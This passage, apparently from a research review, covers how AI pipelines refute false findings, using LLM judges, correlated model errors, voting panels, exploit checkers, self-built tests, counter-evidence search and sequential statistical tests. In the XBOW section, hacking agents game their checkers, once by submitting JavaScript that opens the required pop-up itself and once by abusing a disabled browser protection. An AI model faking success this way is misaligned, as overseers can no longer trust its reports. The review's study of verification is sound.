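| Second reviewer saw questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 20% |
| Second reviewer saw only the item | 3.10 | 9.70 | 17% |

Repeated reports of the same error also lower a reviewer's precision. With questions and answers, the second round found 0.37 more planted errors per item but added 3.24 false findings. Song's explanation is that the first round has already found the easy errors, but a reviewer asked to look again still reports something. Some reviewers also began criticising the author's answers instead of the item. In a pilot, telling them not to do this only reduced false findings from 11.4 to 10.5 per item.

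Song concludes that one round is best, but part of the loss from adding rounds comes from pooling their results. Two reviews often find the same real errors, while their false findings overlap less, so a combined list has lower precision. When Song kept only the findings that appeared in at least two of three independent reviews, F1 was 39.3, slightly above the 37.6 for one review.

A pipeline that runs its refuter more than once would be safer if it rejected a candidate only when two sessions independently raised the same objection.

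### The claim without the argument

A refuter in a new session can still read the hunting agent's case for its finding. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured the effect of withholding it. They gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, which was right in 84 cases and wrong in 96. The models judged each answer alone and then with various explanations, all by GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows averages across the 14 judges:

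| What the judge saw | Right answers kept | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 76.7% | 42.4% |
| With a plain justification | 87.4% | 29.7% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 28.6% |
| With a deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 29.9% |

Ordinary justifications misled judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. After judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", they accepted it in 36% to 39% of cases when given a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the explanation had no specific content.

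Withholding the argument mostly made the judges stricter. Cai and colleagues found no clear change in the judges' average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example of 200 candidates, 50 of them true, these rates would leave 44 true and 105 false findings with a plain justification, and 38 true and 86 false without one. Precision would rise only from 29% to 31%. Withholding the justification would remove 19 more false findings and about five more true ones, which is worthwhile only if missing a true finding is less than about 3.6 times as bad as having to check a false one.

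Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught more than 60% of the wrong answers with or without an explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna did better with a plain justification, catching 38.5% of wrong answers instead of 28.1% and keeping 83% of right ones instead of 77%. Withholding the justification from a model like Luna would have made it a worse refuter on both measures.

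The judges in this experiment could see the image, so they did not need the explanation. But a hunting agent's argument may include facts that make the finding true, such as an unusual build setting, a caller in another repository or an input that triggers the flaw. Without those facts, a refuter may reject a real flaw because it cannot see how an attacker would reach it.

As a compromise, the refuter could receive the file and line, the claimed effect and any triggering input, but not the finder's reasoning or confidence. Neither Song nor Cai and colleagues tested this. Even this evidence can narrow a refuter's attention. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, between 35% and 70% of the judges' wrong acceptances of programs involved running only the test cases that the debaters had supplied. The refuter should therefore have to try its own test cases too.

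The pipeline could also show the refuter the full argument only after a rejection, so that it can reconsider. This could recover true findings that depend on context the refuter lacked, but the results with "definitely incorrect" answers suggest that it would also bring back many false ones. In the second decision, the refuter should give more weight to new facts than to a well-written explanation of the old ones.

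A refuter's arguments can also sway the people who review its rejections. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) finds that arguments written by language models against an answer lowered people's ratings of both right and wrong answers, with much larger drops for the right ones. The drops may have been larger because right answers started with higher ratings. Still, a reviewer who sees only the refuter's objection could too readily confirm the rejection of a true finding.

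### A model from another family

A refuter from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

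More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On HELM, having the same developer raised agreement by about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both give the correct answer would then count as making the same error. Strong models make few errors, so faulty keys would affect their results most.

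*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even higher agreement. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A different model can still help even when models' errors are correlated. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured how much precision rose when only the answers a verifier accepted were kept. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

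Strong reasoning models again gained little from checking themselves, and their solutions suggest that they already check their work unprompted. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a strong model checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, which make more errors and probably ones that are easier to catch. This may explain some of the advantage of cross-family checking. A pipeline whose hunter and refuter are equally strong could gain less than these averages.

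In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 30 Korean items to test three outside reviewers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best of them, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 32.3, not significantly above the 28.6 for Claude in a new session. Flash, the lightweight model, scored 24.0, so a different model may be no improvement if it is also weaker.

The models found partly different errors. Two Claude sessions overlapped on 52% of the planted errors that either found, while Claude and the outside models overlapped on 37% to 46%. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But on the items available for comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that was not significant. The mixed pair may therefore have done better than two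 Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. When Song repeated the comparison on an older public benchmark, mixing models gave no detectable advantage.

The results also depended on the material. With identical prompts, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7 to 29.8) but lower on documents (24.5 to 40.7). Withholding the original request from the three outside models raised recall by one to four percentage points and lowered precision by about one, though Song did not test these changes for significance.

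A different model may also have its own gaps in knowledge. Using a rough keyword count, Song found that 136 of the outside models' 1,995 false findings were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A refuter with similar gaps could reject a true finding about a recent library. Letting it look up the documentation should help more than asking it to be careful.

### Why similar judges add little to a panel

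If one refuter is unreliable, a natural response is to run several and take a majority vote. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, show how correlated errors limit the benefit. Their formula assumes that some questions are easy for a judge and others hard. Each question has its own probability that a vote will be right, drawn from a beta distribution with two parameters, α and β. If *p* is the judge's overall accuracy and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of repeated votes, then

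α = *p*(1/*ρ* − 1) and β = (1 − *p*)(1/*ρ* − 1)

The panel's predicted accuracy is the probability that most of its votes are right. When *ρ* is close to 1, the judge is either always right or always wrong on nearly every question, so adding votes barely changes this accuracy.

Take a judge that is right 80% of the time, with *ρ* = 0.7. Then α is 0.34 and β is 0.09. With three votes, all are right 72.5% of the time and exactly two are right 8.0% of the time, so the panel's accuracy is 80.5%. Three independent votes would reach 89.6%. The formula gives these results for other correlations:

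| Correlation *ρ* | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 83.6% | 85.0% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Yang and colleagues measured the correlation, *ρ*, by calling the same model repeatedly, as a pipeline does when it runs several fresh sessions. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons between two responses, *ρ* was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions corrected for the correlation. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Running several fresh sessions of one model can therefore add little accuracy over running one.

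Mixing families helps less than the number of company names suggests. The finding that nine judges are worth about two independent votes, which Gupta and Joshi's survey also reports, comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges came from seven families and decided whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or had no bearing on another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, the effective number of votes is

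*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five would be equivalent to 1.95, and no number of judges with the same correlation could exceed 2.6. The correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. Using only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

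All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, and some of the items are open to interpretation. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes. In software, Agarwal's refuters also unanimously rejected a real flaw.

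A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A team needs labelled candidates to find out which model is best before it can replace its panel with one refuter.

When each refuter has a veto, the only false candidates that get through are those that every refuter accepts. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that pairwise correlations between models do not determine how often all of them fail together. All the models failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500, about 2.5 times the share predicted from pairwise correlations. There were no such failures among 130 questions from a subset of GPQA, a science benchmark. A team should therefore run its whole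 panel on known false candidates and count how many get past every refuter.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. The method is most reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) by running 27 programs on a million random inputs. Programmers at two universities had written the programs from one specification for a missile-launch decision. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later reported that each program was extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would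 have if their failures were independent.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two stressed that they had examined only whether the programs' failures were statistically independent. Programs with correlated failures can still be more reliable together than alone.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial test of 200 cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million further inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, though a trio was not necessarily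 better than the best single program. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 had no failures.

Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard to implement. A hunting agent and a refuter from different companies could likewise make the same error if the definition of a vulnerability is vague. Specifying exactly what an attacker must control and what harm must follow would address that error, whichever models the pipeline uses.

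## Refuting with outside evidence: tests, searches and statistics

If two models misread a specification in the same way, their answers will match, but outside evidence can expose the mistake. In Agarwal's pipeline, for example, a single test disproved a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL.

How much one test result settles depends on the claim. One valid input that produces a wrong output refutes the claim that a program is correct. One successful attack proves that a program has a vulnerability, but a failed attack rules out only that attack. To refute a claimed vulnerability, the refuter has to find something that blocks every attack, such as a check that all input passes through. Bug-finding pipelines therefore use tests mainly to confirm findings, and their designers have to decide what to do with a finding that no test confirms.

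### Secrets that only a successful attack can reveal

In the 2025 talk on XBOW's hacking agents, Dolan-Gavitt reported that simply asking a language model whether a vulnerability was real produced a very high false positive rate. An agent with tools also failed when it tried to show it could read a server's password file. Because of a quoting mistake in its command, it read the password file on its own machine instead.

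XBOW requires the agent to supply evidence that non-AI code can check. In the simplest case, XBOW plants a long random string before the attack somewhere an attacker should not be able to reach, such as a file on the server, a database or an internal web server. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly broken in, because it could not have guessed it. People can also plant strings in private profiles or administrators' pages to test for faults in access control.

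Planting a secret requires control over the target, so on other people's websites XBOW's code repeats the attack and looks for its effect. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser, the agent gives the checker a web address. The checker opens it in an automated browser and looks for a pop-up with a set message on the right site. For SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query, the agent provides two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another for five seconds. The checker sends both and measures the difference in response times.

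The checker's errors depend on the type of evidence it requires. Suppose an agent claims that it can read any file on a server. XBOW could ask for one request that returns the password file, or for a script that returns any file the checker names. According to Dolan-Gavitt's slides, asking for the single request lets through more false findings, while asking for the script misses more real ones. For instance, a flaw that exposes only some files might fail the script's test.

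Agents also cheated some checkers. One checker did not verify that a submitted address was an ordinary web address, so an agent submitted a line of JavaScript that opened the pop-up by itself. Another ran with a browser protection switched off, which an agent used to rewrite the browser's history. Planted secrets are harder to fake than a pop-up, but they aren't available for every target or type of flaw.

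XBOW used these checks on web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and attacked each application 100 times for each of several types of flaw. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more waiting. The talk's title includes a claim of zero false positives, but the slides give no measured rate and describe one kind that remains. Some applications for home file servers deliberately let users read every file, so an agent can retrieve the secret without finding a flaw. Most of OSS-Scanner's reports to curl had a similar weakness.

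### Tests that a model builds itself

*OpenAnt* describes a more general approach, in which a model builds a new test environment for each finding. Its evaluation covered eight open-source projects with 64,132 functions. Conventional program analysis and two rounds of model review narrowed these to 376 suspected vulnerabilities. A refutation stage kept 190, and tests reproduced 144 of them.

In the refutation stage, Claude Opus 4 plays a remote attacker who has only a web browser and no server access or administrator's password. It must try several different attacks before concluding that none works, because early experiments with a single line of attack often missed real flaws. The attack must also harm someone other than the attacker. Common reasons for rejection were input checks, login requirements and protections built into browsers.

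Claude Sonnet 4 then writes an attack script and instructions for building the software environment it needs. The pipeline runs both in an isolated container with a two-minute limit. If the test itself crashes, the model sees the error message and can correct the test up to three times. The results for the 190 findings were:

| Result of the test | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack reproduced | 144 | 75.8% |
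| Inconclusive | 24 | 12.6% |
| Attack not reproduced | 13 | 6.8% |
| Error in the test | 8 | 4.2% |
| Attack blocked | 1 | 0.5% |

Only the 14 attacks that failed or were blocked are evidence against a finding. The other 32 unsuccessful tests were inconclusive. Some flaws depend on precise timing or on several services working together, which a small container can't easily reproduce. A pipeline that reported only reproduced findings would discard all 46, including any real flaws that were hard to test.

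The 144 successes are weaker evidence than XBOW's planted secrets, because the same model writes the environment, the attack and the code that reports success. A model that misunderstands the application could build the same mistake into its test. If all the successes are genuine, at least 76% of the findings that survived refutation were true.

The evaluation gives no kept share because the pipeline didn't test the 186 findings that the refuter rejected. Testing them should have cost less than $400, since detection, refutation and the 190 tests that the pipeline did run cost about that much in total. Most of the evaluation's $1,461 cost (73%) went on deciding which functions an attacker could reach.

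### Running the code behind a scientific claim

Even when code is available, running it may not test the claim. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks the claims in research papers against the literature, the derivations and the authors' code. Before running any code, the system writes a plan that names the claim and the result that would test it. It may install missing software or correct file paths, but it must not change the experiment. A result counts only if the run used the same data, measure and model as the claim.

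The system labels each claim Supported, Flawed, Questioned or Unverified. It uses Flawed only when no reasonable explanation from the authors could justify the claim. Questioned means there is a specific doubt the authors might answer, and Unverified means there is too little evidence. A run that fails for lack of data or computing power therefore doesn't count against the paper.

On the 28 papers with code, the system labelled 80.0% of the sound claims "Supported" when it could run code and 76.8% when it couldn't. It gave the same label to 6.5% of the flawed or questionable claims when it could run code and 8.0% when it couldn't. Running code reduced both kinds of error, which a change in strictness alone would not do. More than half of the benefit disappeared when the system ran code without first writing a plan.

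The gains are small partly because the experiments seldom worked. Half of the 28 papers had at least one experiment that ran to completion, and only eight yielded valid evidence about a claim. The averages include the other 20 papers, so they understate how much a usable result helps, but eight papers are too few to estimate that effect well. Model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper, and the total cost averaged $14.40 for papers with a completed experiment.

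Yue and colleagues' system tested a paper's claim that written instructions controlled the appearance of computer-generated city scenes. It ran the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district" and found that the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the textures. It also measured an image-quality score of 390 to 392, where lower is better, while the paper had reported 369. The system could not find the cause of this gap, so it marked the performance claim Questioned instead of Flawed.

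### Whether models can find counterexamples

A refuter that can reject a claim only with a working counterexample will almost never reject a true claim, but it may fail to find counterexamples to false ones. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how often models find such counterexamples. They collected 324 incorrect programs from programming contests and asked models to produce a valid input on which each program would fail. The models could write code to generate the input. A script then checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules and compared the program's output with that of a correct solution.

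With a plain prompt, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found a counterexample for 8.6% of the programs. Its contest rating implied that it could solve 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. Showing it a correct solution raised its success rate only to 9.3%, and letting it run code did not help. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 5.8% to 8.6% when it could run code.

Sinha and colleagues chose programs with subtle errors. Half had passed at least 17 of the contest's tests before failing, and the researchers removed any program that a minute of random testing could break. The models would probably have done better on ordinary bugs. Still, a refuter that catches only 9% of false candidates would be of little use. Given 200 candidates, 50 of them true, it would keep all the true ones and about 136 of the 150 false ones, raising precision from 25% to 27%.

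These figures date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. *ArgGYM* (2026) tests reasoning about arguments that can defeat one another, and uses software to check the answers. On its "Counter" task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70. This is only indirect evidence of progress on Sinha and colleagues' problem, because the task does not involve finding inputs that break a program.

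### Searching for evidence against an answer

For factual claims, outside evidence usually comes from documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for passages similar to the user's question and gives them to the model. If the question contains a false assumption, the search may return passages that repeat it. For example, a search for the health benefits of eating glass could return satire that lists them.

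Ravishankara (2025), in *FVA-RAG*, tested a system that also searches for evidence against its own answer. The main model drafts an answer from the first set of passages, then writes search queries intended to refute it. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, compares the draft with each passage these queries find. If it puts the probability of contradiction at 50% or more for any passage, the main model rewrites the answer using the new evidence. In one example, the draft repeated the television myth that a defibrillator can restart a flatlined heart, and the second search found medical guidelines that recommend CPR instead.

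The test used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions. Ravishankara compared the system with prompted versions of two other methods, Self-RAG and CRAG, which check the retrieved passages but don't search specifically for counter-evidence. All three used GPT-4o, the same documents and the same limits on searching:

| Document collection | Self-RAG | CRAG | FVA-RAG | Drafts that FVA-RAG overturned |
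|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.1% | 71.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% |
| With added counter-evidence | 72.2% | 73.9% | 80.0% | 29.3% |

The gains are substantial, but the experiment did not include the same system without its second search, so it can't isolate the effect of trying to refute the draft. With the enriched collection, the system overturned 39 more drafts but answered only two more questions correctly. Ravishankara does not report how many of the overturned drafts had been right. The questions also favour a system that tends to reject its drafts, since many tempting answers to TruthfulQA are wrong. The second search adds cost and delay, which the experiment did not measure.

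Rejecting a draft whenever any one passage seems to contradict it has the same drawback as giving each refuter a veto, because each additional passage is another chance to reject a correct draft. If each of three passages had an independent 5% chance of seeming to contradict a correct draft, the system would reject about 14% of correct drafts. The smaller model also judges only whether a passage contradicts the draft, not whether the passage is true, and a search for arguments against a well-established fact will often find someone who denies it.

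*FALCA* uses a more careful rule. Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FALCA*, built a system for questions that require long web searches, such as identifying a person from several obscure clues. One agent searches and proposes candidate answers. Other agents, called falsifiers, each receive one candidate in a separate session and look for evidence against it. A falsifier must choose one of three verdicts:

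- "Reject" requires a contradiction with a firm condition in the question, an answer of the wrong type, or a better-supported interpretation that makes the candidate untenable.
- "Survive" requires direct support for the key conditions. Failing to find a contradiction is not enough.
- "Uncertain" covers incomplete or indirect evidence.

The falsifier must open authoritative pages before rejecting a candidate, because short extracts in search results are too unreliable. It also suggests further searches, so a rejection can help the first agent find the right answer. In one case, the first candidate for a question about an Indian sportsperson matched the clues about an award and a gold medal. The falsifier found that the candidate was born after Indian independence and won the medal in Guangzhou, but the question required a birth before independence and an event in a capital city. Its suggested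 searches led to the correct answer.

Dou and colleagues tested the small model Qwen3.5-4B in three versions: alone, with an untrained falsifier, and after training on the whole process of proposing and refuting answers. Scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | No falsifier | Untrained falsifier | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 32.7 | 39.0 | 56.0 |
| GAIA | 65.0 | 62.1 | 72.8 |
| DeepSearchQA | 62.6 | 63.3 | 70.8 |
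| xbench-2510 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| WideSearch-en | 53.9 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| Average | 51.8 | 55.5 | 64.7 |

The untrained falsifier raised the average by 3.7 points, mostly through gains on BrowseComp and WideSearch-en, but lowered the score on GAIA, a broader test of planning and tool use. Training added 9.2 points, but not through better refutation alone, because it also taught the searching agent how to search and how to use the falsifier's reports. Removing the falsifier from the trained system lowered its average to 52.8, though that drop may overstate the falsifier's value because the system had learned to rely on its reports.

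These scores measure only final answers, so we can't tell from them what share of correct answers the falsifiers kept or what share of wrong ones they caught. The process also uses a lot of compute, with the trained system averaging about 80 turns, 64 searches and 8.7 million tokens.

### When a search finds nothing

A falsifier that treats missing evidence as a contradiction can reject most of the true claims it checks. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured this with bibliographic references, which language models often invent. They looked up 1,119 references, 513 of them real, in three databases: CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv. A program counted a database as confirming a reference if it returned a sufficiently similar title. The researchers then compared several rules for deciding which references to flag as false, using the same search results for the first three:

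| Rule for flagging a reference | Real references wrongly flagged | False references caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any database fails to confirm it | 72.9% | 83.5% |
| Fewer than half confirm it | 20.1% | 41.7% |
| All three fail to confirm it | 4.9% | 25.1% |
| The team's own tool, which also checks for contradictions | 5.1% | 82.0% |

The databases are incomplete and differ in coverage. These rates imply that each one failed to confirm about a third of the real references on average, so a rule that flags a reference whenever any one database fails to confirm it will flag most of the real ones.

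Requiring all three checks to fail before rejecting a reference protects real references but misses most of the false ones. Many false references combine a real title with the wrong authors or venue, so the title search still finds a match. The team's tool, bibtex-updater, recovers most of the lost detections by comparing the details. If a database lists different authors for the paper, the tool can reject the reference and give the mismatch as the reason.

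Kim and colleagues developed this tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere. The comparison of the first three rules is more general, although it used a simple program to match titles, and a language model might judge differently.

Language models with access to the databases also wrongly flagged real references, as the strictest rule did. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real references and detected 83.7% of false ones. When it could look references up, those rates rose to 47.8% and 96.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of wrongly flagged references rose more, from 12.7% to 43.1%, when it could call bibtex-updater as a tool. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to flag a reference as soon as one search finds no match.

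Changing the order of the checks helped a great deal. When bibtex-updater ran first and sent Sonnet only the 237 references that it could not settle itself, the combination caught 99.0% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. The model had fewer opportunities to reject a reference that the databases had already confirmed. This result also depends on the specially designed tool, but in other pipelines too, a refuter should not reopen a question that a reliable test has settled.

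A search can also find nothing because it did not run properly. During the experiment, a fourth database, Semantic Scholar, returned access errors. A program that records such an error as "no record found" treats a database outage as evidence against every reference. A security test that crashes before it reaches the suspected flaw can likewise be mistaken for evidence against the flaw. A refuter therefore needs separate outcomes for a contradiction, a completed search with no result, and a failed search.

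If 2% of references were false, about one in four of bibtex-updater's flags would be correct, compared with one in 44 under the rule that any failed search is enough to flag a reference. An editor using that rule would have to check nearly three quarters of all references.

### Combining inconclusive results

When no single result is decisive, a pipeline needs a way to combine several weak ones. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for this, called POPPER. POPPER tests scientific hypotheses such as "this gene regulates the production of that protein" by trying to refute the null hypothesis that there is no such relationship.

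One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the null hypothesis. For example, if a gene has nothing to do with a disease, its activity should not differ between cells involved in the disease and other cells. Another agent finds suitable data and runs a statistical test, which gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no difference. The agents can repeat this with other consequences until the evidence is strong enough or they run out of attempts.

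Repeated testing normally produces false discoveries. If a researcher runs ten independent tests on a false hypothesis and accepts it as soon as one p-value falls below 0.05, there is a 40% chance of accepting it. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. The conversion formula is

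*e* = *κ*·*p*^(*κ* − 1), with *κ* between 0 and 1

If *κ* is one half, this becomes *e* = 0.5/√*p*. When the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of *e* is 1.

POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. For a rate of 5%, the product must reach 20. Here is an invented example with three tests:

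| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 3.125 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 10 | 31.25 |

The first result would be significant by the usual standard, but it isn't enough for POPPER to accept the hypothesis. The second test finds nothing and lowers the product. The third raises the product above 20, so POPPER stops and accepts the hypothesis. A single test would have needed a p-value of 0.000625 or less to reach 20. The requirement is this strict because POPPER is free to continue testing.

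A series of bets shows why this works. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each round of a game that is fair or slightly unfavourable. Whatever rule decides when to stop, the gambler will have at most one dollar on average. The chance of stopping with at least 20 dollars is therefore at most one in 20, since a higher chance would by itself push the average above one dollar. If the null hypothesis is true, the product of the e-values behaves like the gambler's money, so it reaches 1/*α* with a probability of at most *α*.

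The guarantee holds only if every consequence the agent tests follows from the null hypothesis, the agent chooses each test without looking at the data it will use, and the p-values are valid. The first condition depends on a model's judgement, because POPPER uses a language model to check that each test is relevant. For instance, two genes might be active in the same tissues for an unrelated reason, and a test that didn't account for this could reject a true null hypothesis.

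Huang and colleagues tried POPPER in six fields, including biology, economics and sociology, and report that it controlled false positives. It performed about as well as nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, in about a tenth of the time.

If the product never reaches 20, the scientific hypothesis may still be true, because the data may have been too sparse or the agents may have tested the wrong consequences. The value of *α* limits how often POPPER accepts false hypotheses, so an *α* of 5% guarantees a caught share of at least 95%. It does not limit how many true hypotheses POPPER misses, and it does not guarantee a precision of 95%, because precision also depends on the base rate.

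## Experiments that remove or vary the checking stage

A refuter's performance on exam questions only roughly predicts its effect in a pipeline, where a particular agent proposes the candidates and other components may already have filtered them. An ablation tests that effect directly by removing one component, running the system again and comparing the results. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) ablates the checking stage of an agent that tests web applications for security flaws.

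In this system, a language model plans the tests and proposes findings, each with captured evidence such as a server's response. A verifier, also a language model, judges whether the evidence supports each finding, and ordinary code carries out the verdict. A separate set of fixed rules, the governor, can lower a finding's severity or mark the finding as false. Only the verifier can restore a severity that the governor has lowered, and it must quote the evidence word for word to do so. Moutesidis does not mention any instruction for the verifier to disprove findings, so this stage is similar to a refutation stage but not the same.

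### A pilot that did not survive review

The pilot ran five versions of the system three times each on Juice Shop, a deliberately flawed practice application. One version had all the controls, and each of the others lacked one, such as the verifier or the memory. Every run of the full system had higher precision than every run without the verifier, and the first write-up called this comparison "clean".

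Moutesidis then told a language model to break the result. It raised several objections that held up:

- A program had graded the findings by keywords in their titles. Its rules were tailored to the titles from these same 15 runs, and it marked anything it didn't recognise as false. In seven runs, it marked a finding false although the governor's log treated a finding with the same title as real.
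- A later round of grading used a model that didn't know which version had produced each finding. At first it saw only a summary of the evidence, so it marked true findings false if their proof was stored elsewhere. Once it saw all the evidence, the full system went from worst of the five to best, while the verdicts on the version without the verifier stayed the same.
- Complete separation between two groups of three runs is common. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six runs score highest, and in two of them one group beats the other entirely. Five versions form ten pairs, so chance alone would produce about one such separation, and the pilot had one.
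- The prompt for another version told the model that it was in "a controlled arm" of an experiment, which could have changed its behaviour.

Moutesidis withdrew the pilot's claims about precision and designed a second study to avoid these faults.

### Twenty runs with and without the stage

Moutesidis pre-registered the second study, fixing the hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the first run. The study consisted of twenty runs in random order, ten with the checking stage and ten without, each on a new copy of Juice Shop. The main agent was always Claude Sonnet 5, and its prompts differed between the two groups by one sentence about the system's configuration.

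| Median per run | With the stage | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings rejected before the report | 2 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Findings reported | 16.5 | 17.5 | 0.054 |
| Precision | 47.1% | 35.3% | 0.0087 |
| Recall, from a list of 20 known flaws | 25% | 20% | 0.158 |

Precision was higher with the stage, but the two groups overlapped. The worst run with the stage scored 29.4%, and the best run without it scored 47.6%. The difference in recall was not significant, but ten runs per group could easily miss a small loss.

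Rejections may not explain the whole gain in precision. A typical run had two rejections, and removing two false findings from a report of 17.5 findings with 35.3% precision would raise precision to only about 40%. Three runs had eight or ten rejections, which accounts for some of the remaining gain. The verifier also repaired findings, and twice it made the main agent supply a quotation that restored a severity rating that had been lowered. In a run without the verifier, a fixed rule misread a genuine finding and discarded it, and nothing in the system could recover it. The main agent could also read the sentence about its configuration, so being told that no verifier would follow may have changed how it worked.

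### Separating the model from the rules

The 20-run study switched off the verifier at the same time as the code that handles its verdicts. To separate their effects, Moutesidis ran a pre-registered factorial experiment on four versions of the system, which had the verifier, the fixed acceptance rules, both or neither. Each version ran five times on Juice Shop and five times on a second practice application, for 40 runs. Nearly every finding on the second application was true in all four versions, so only Juice Shop could show a difference in precision.

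The last column gives *s*/(1 − *c*), the factor by which filtering multiplies the odds that a finding is true. The shares cover both applications.

| Version | Median precision on Juice Shop | Kept share | Caught share | *s*/(1 − *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.0% | 96.2% | 1.7% | 0.98 |
| Rules only | 31.2% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Verifier only | 44.4% | 98.9% | 17.5% | 1.20 |
| Both | 50.0% | 93.8% | 22.6% | 1.21 |

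The rules alone rejected no false findings, and the governor marked no finding false in any of the 40 runs. The verifier made 29 of the 34 rejections, and a few basic pattern checks, which stayed on in every version, made the other five. The model therefore did most of the filtering, while the code enforced and recorded its verdicts. The low precision with rules alone is probably due to chance, since that version had only five runs.

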